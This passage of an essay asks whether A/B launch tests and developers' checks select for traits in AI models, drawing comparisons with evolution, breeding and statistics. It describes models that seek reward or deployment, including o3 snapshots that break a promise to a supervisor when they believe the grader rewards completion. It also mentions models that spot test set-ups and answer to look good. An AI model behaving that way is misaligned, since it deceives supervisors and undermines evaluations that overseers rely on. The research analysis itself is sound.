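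Launch tests select far more weakly than training does, so these other influences should matter even more. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 aimed at being released, and always won its test. A company that picked the best of four candidates for each of 20 releases would test 80, and the chance that any of them had this aim would be at most 8%. A/B tests could therefore spread the aim only if training produced it fairly often.

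The essay also treats developers' checks as a second source of selection, which can work against training. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward should accept, which would expose it. A model that cares about being deployed would refuse, just as a well-behaved one would. Ideally such checks select for the motives developers intended, but because developers can select only on what they notice, the checks may also select for motives that are harder to detect. The human judgement that distinguishes a company from a learning algorithm therefore also exerts selection pressure.

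Mallen later wrote that the model leaves out some important causes. One is an AI's reflection on its goals, which might turn out to be the main cause. Another is culture, if AI systems come to share memories and ideas with each other during deployment.

### Could a model act on its knowledge of launch tests?

Daniel Paleka worried that if a model had learned that it must do well in an A/B test to reach production, it might behave during training in ways that protect its ability to retain users. Language models have learned roughly how companies train and deploy them, and in some experiments they have used that information to preserve certain goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the theoretical form of such a model, a "deployment influence seeker" that aims to be selected even if that means getting less reward.

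The best evidence for part of this concerns training rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during its training and before any safety training.

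| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have given similar rates in both columns. The late snapshot's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would score well, which supports the strongest of the three claims in this setting. This dependence also grew during training. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a model trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

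These results don't show that any model has aimed to win an A/B test. The documents described graders, and safety training might have changed the results. An A/B test would also be harder for a model to influence deliberately, because conversations in the test look like any others and each has a tiny effect on the average. A model that aimed to win would have to please users all the time, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary habit of pleasing them.

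The same method could test Paleka's suggestion directly. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that its maker releases whichever version brings users back most often, and another copy to believe that speed in finishing users' tasks decides the release. If the first copy asked more unnecessary questions than the second, it would be acting on its beliefs about launch tests. The results could still mislead, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such set-ups as tests and choose the answer that looks good.

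### Objections to the comparison with evolution

Much of this reasoning borrows from evolution, and some researchers think the comparison is misleading. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes objects to the idea that an automated outer search will do most of the design work for human-level AI, as evolution did for the brain. He argues that engineers have invented and understood every important learning algorithm. He prefers to compare the genome to the program code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution.

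Byrnes accepts that an outer search may tune a few settings of a design people have made. A release cycle is closer to this kind of tuning, so his objection gives reason to doubt that A/B tests will produce new abilities, but not that they will shift a product's manner.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a different inference, that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities did. Before culture, what an animal learned was lost when it died, and only genes passed to the next generation. Pope estimates that a human brain makes over a billion updates in 20 years, so progress became vastly faster once culture let people pass on even a little of what they had learned. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so he doesn't expect a similar jump.

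A release cycle differs from biological evolution because the next variant can start from the current model's weights and inherit everything the model has learned, including flattery. Pope's general rule is to apply a lesson from evolution only if the mechanism behind it also applies. By that standard, the covariance between a trait and success applies to product releases, but blind mutation mostly doesn't, because engineers guide which changes are proposed.

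### Other ways to describe the loop

The covariance still applies in selective breeding, but a person chooses the parents. Breeders predict progress with the equation R = h²S, where S is the chosen parents' lead over the average, h² is the share of that lead their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting gain in the next generation. If a company copies the winner exactly, h² becomes the fraction of the winner's measured lead that is real rather than due to luck, which was a half in the earlier example with equal noise and true variation. A breeder can also reject an animal for a bad temper that nobody measured, so this description allows for vetoes. It predicts that progress will stop when candidates no longer differ, but it fits less well where developers deliberately create the variation they need.

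Bayesian optimisation is a method for improving a design when each test takes a lot of time or money. It keeps a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the design, updates it after every test, and next tries a design that is likely either to score well or to improve the estimate. Unlike REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, it learns as readily from a failure as from a success. Copilot's team also learned from failure when it redirected its training. But Bayesian optimisation would sometimes test a variant that will probably lose, just to learn from it, whereas companies screen variants offline to keep likely losers away from users.

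Statisticians face a similar choice when they fit several models to data and keep the one with the best score. This description predicts the winner's curse, which also affected the comparison of launch rules at Netflix. One new rule looked far better than another when analysts chose winners and measured gains on the same users, but the two looked about equal when they measured the gains on different users. This description is the most useful one for estimating what a release has gained, but it is little help in understanding where the next candidates will come from or how a trait could build up over 20 releases.

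Competition between firms doesn't need an experimenter, random assignment or a control group, because users leave one product for another on their own. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that companies vary and undergo selection but hardly evolve, because a successful firm can't copy itself. But software can be copied exactly, and rivals can imitate a chatbot's manner much more easily than a company's culture.

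If the market selects models, a manager's veto protects users less than it seems to, because a company that rejects popular variants may lose users to one that releases them. OpenAI's "Code Orange" over its safer model shows how strong that pressure can be. Market selection would also spread engaging chatbots even among companies that never run A/B tests. If relationship-seeking has risen as fast in those companies' models as in others, launch tests can't be its main cause.
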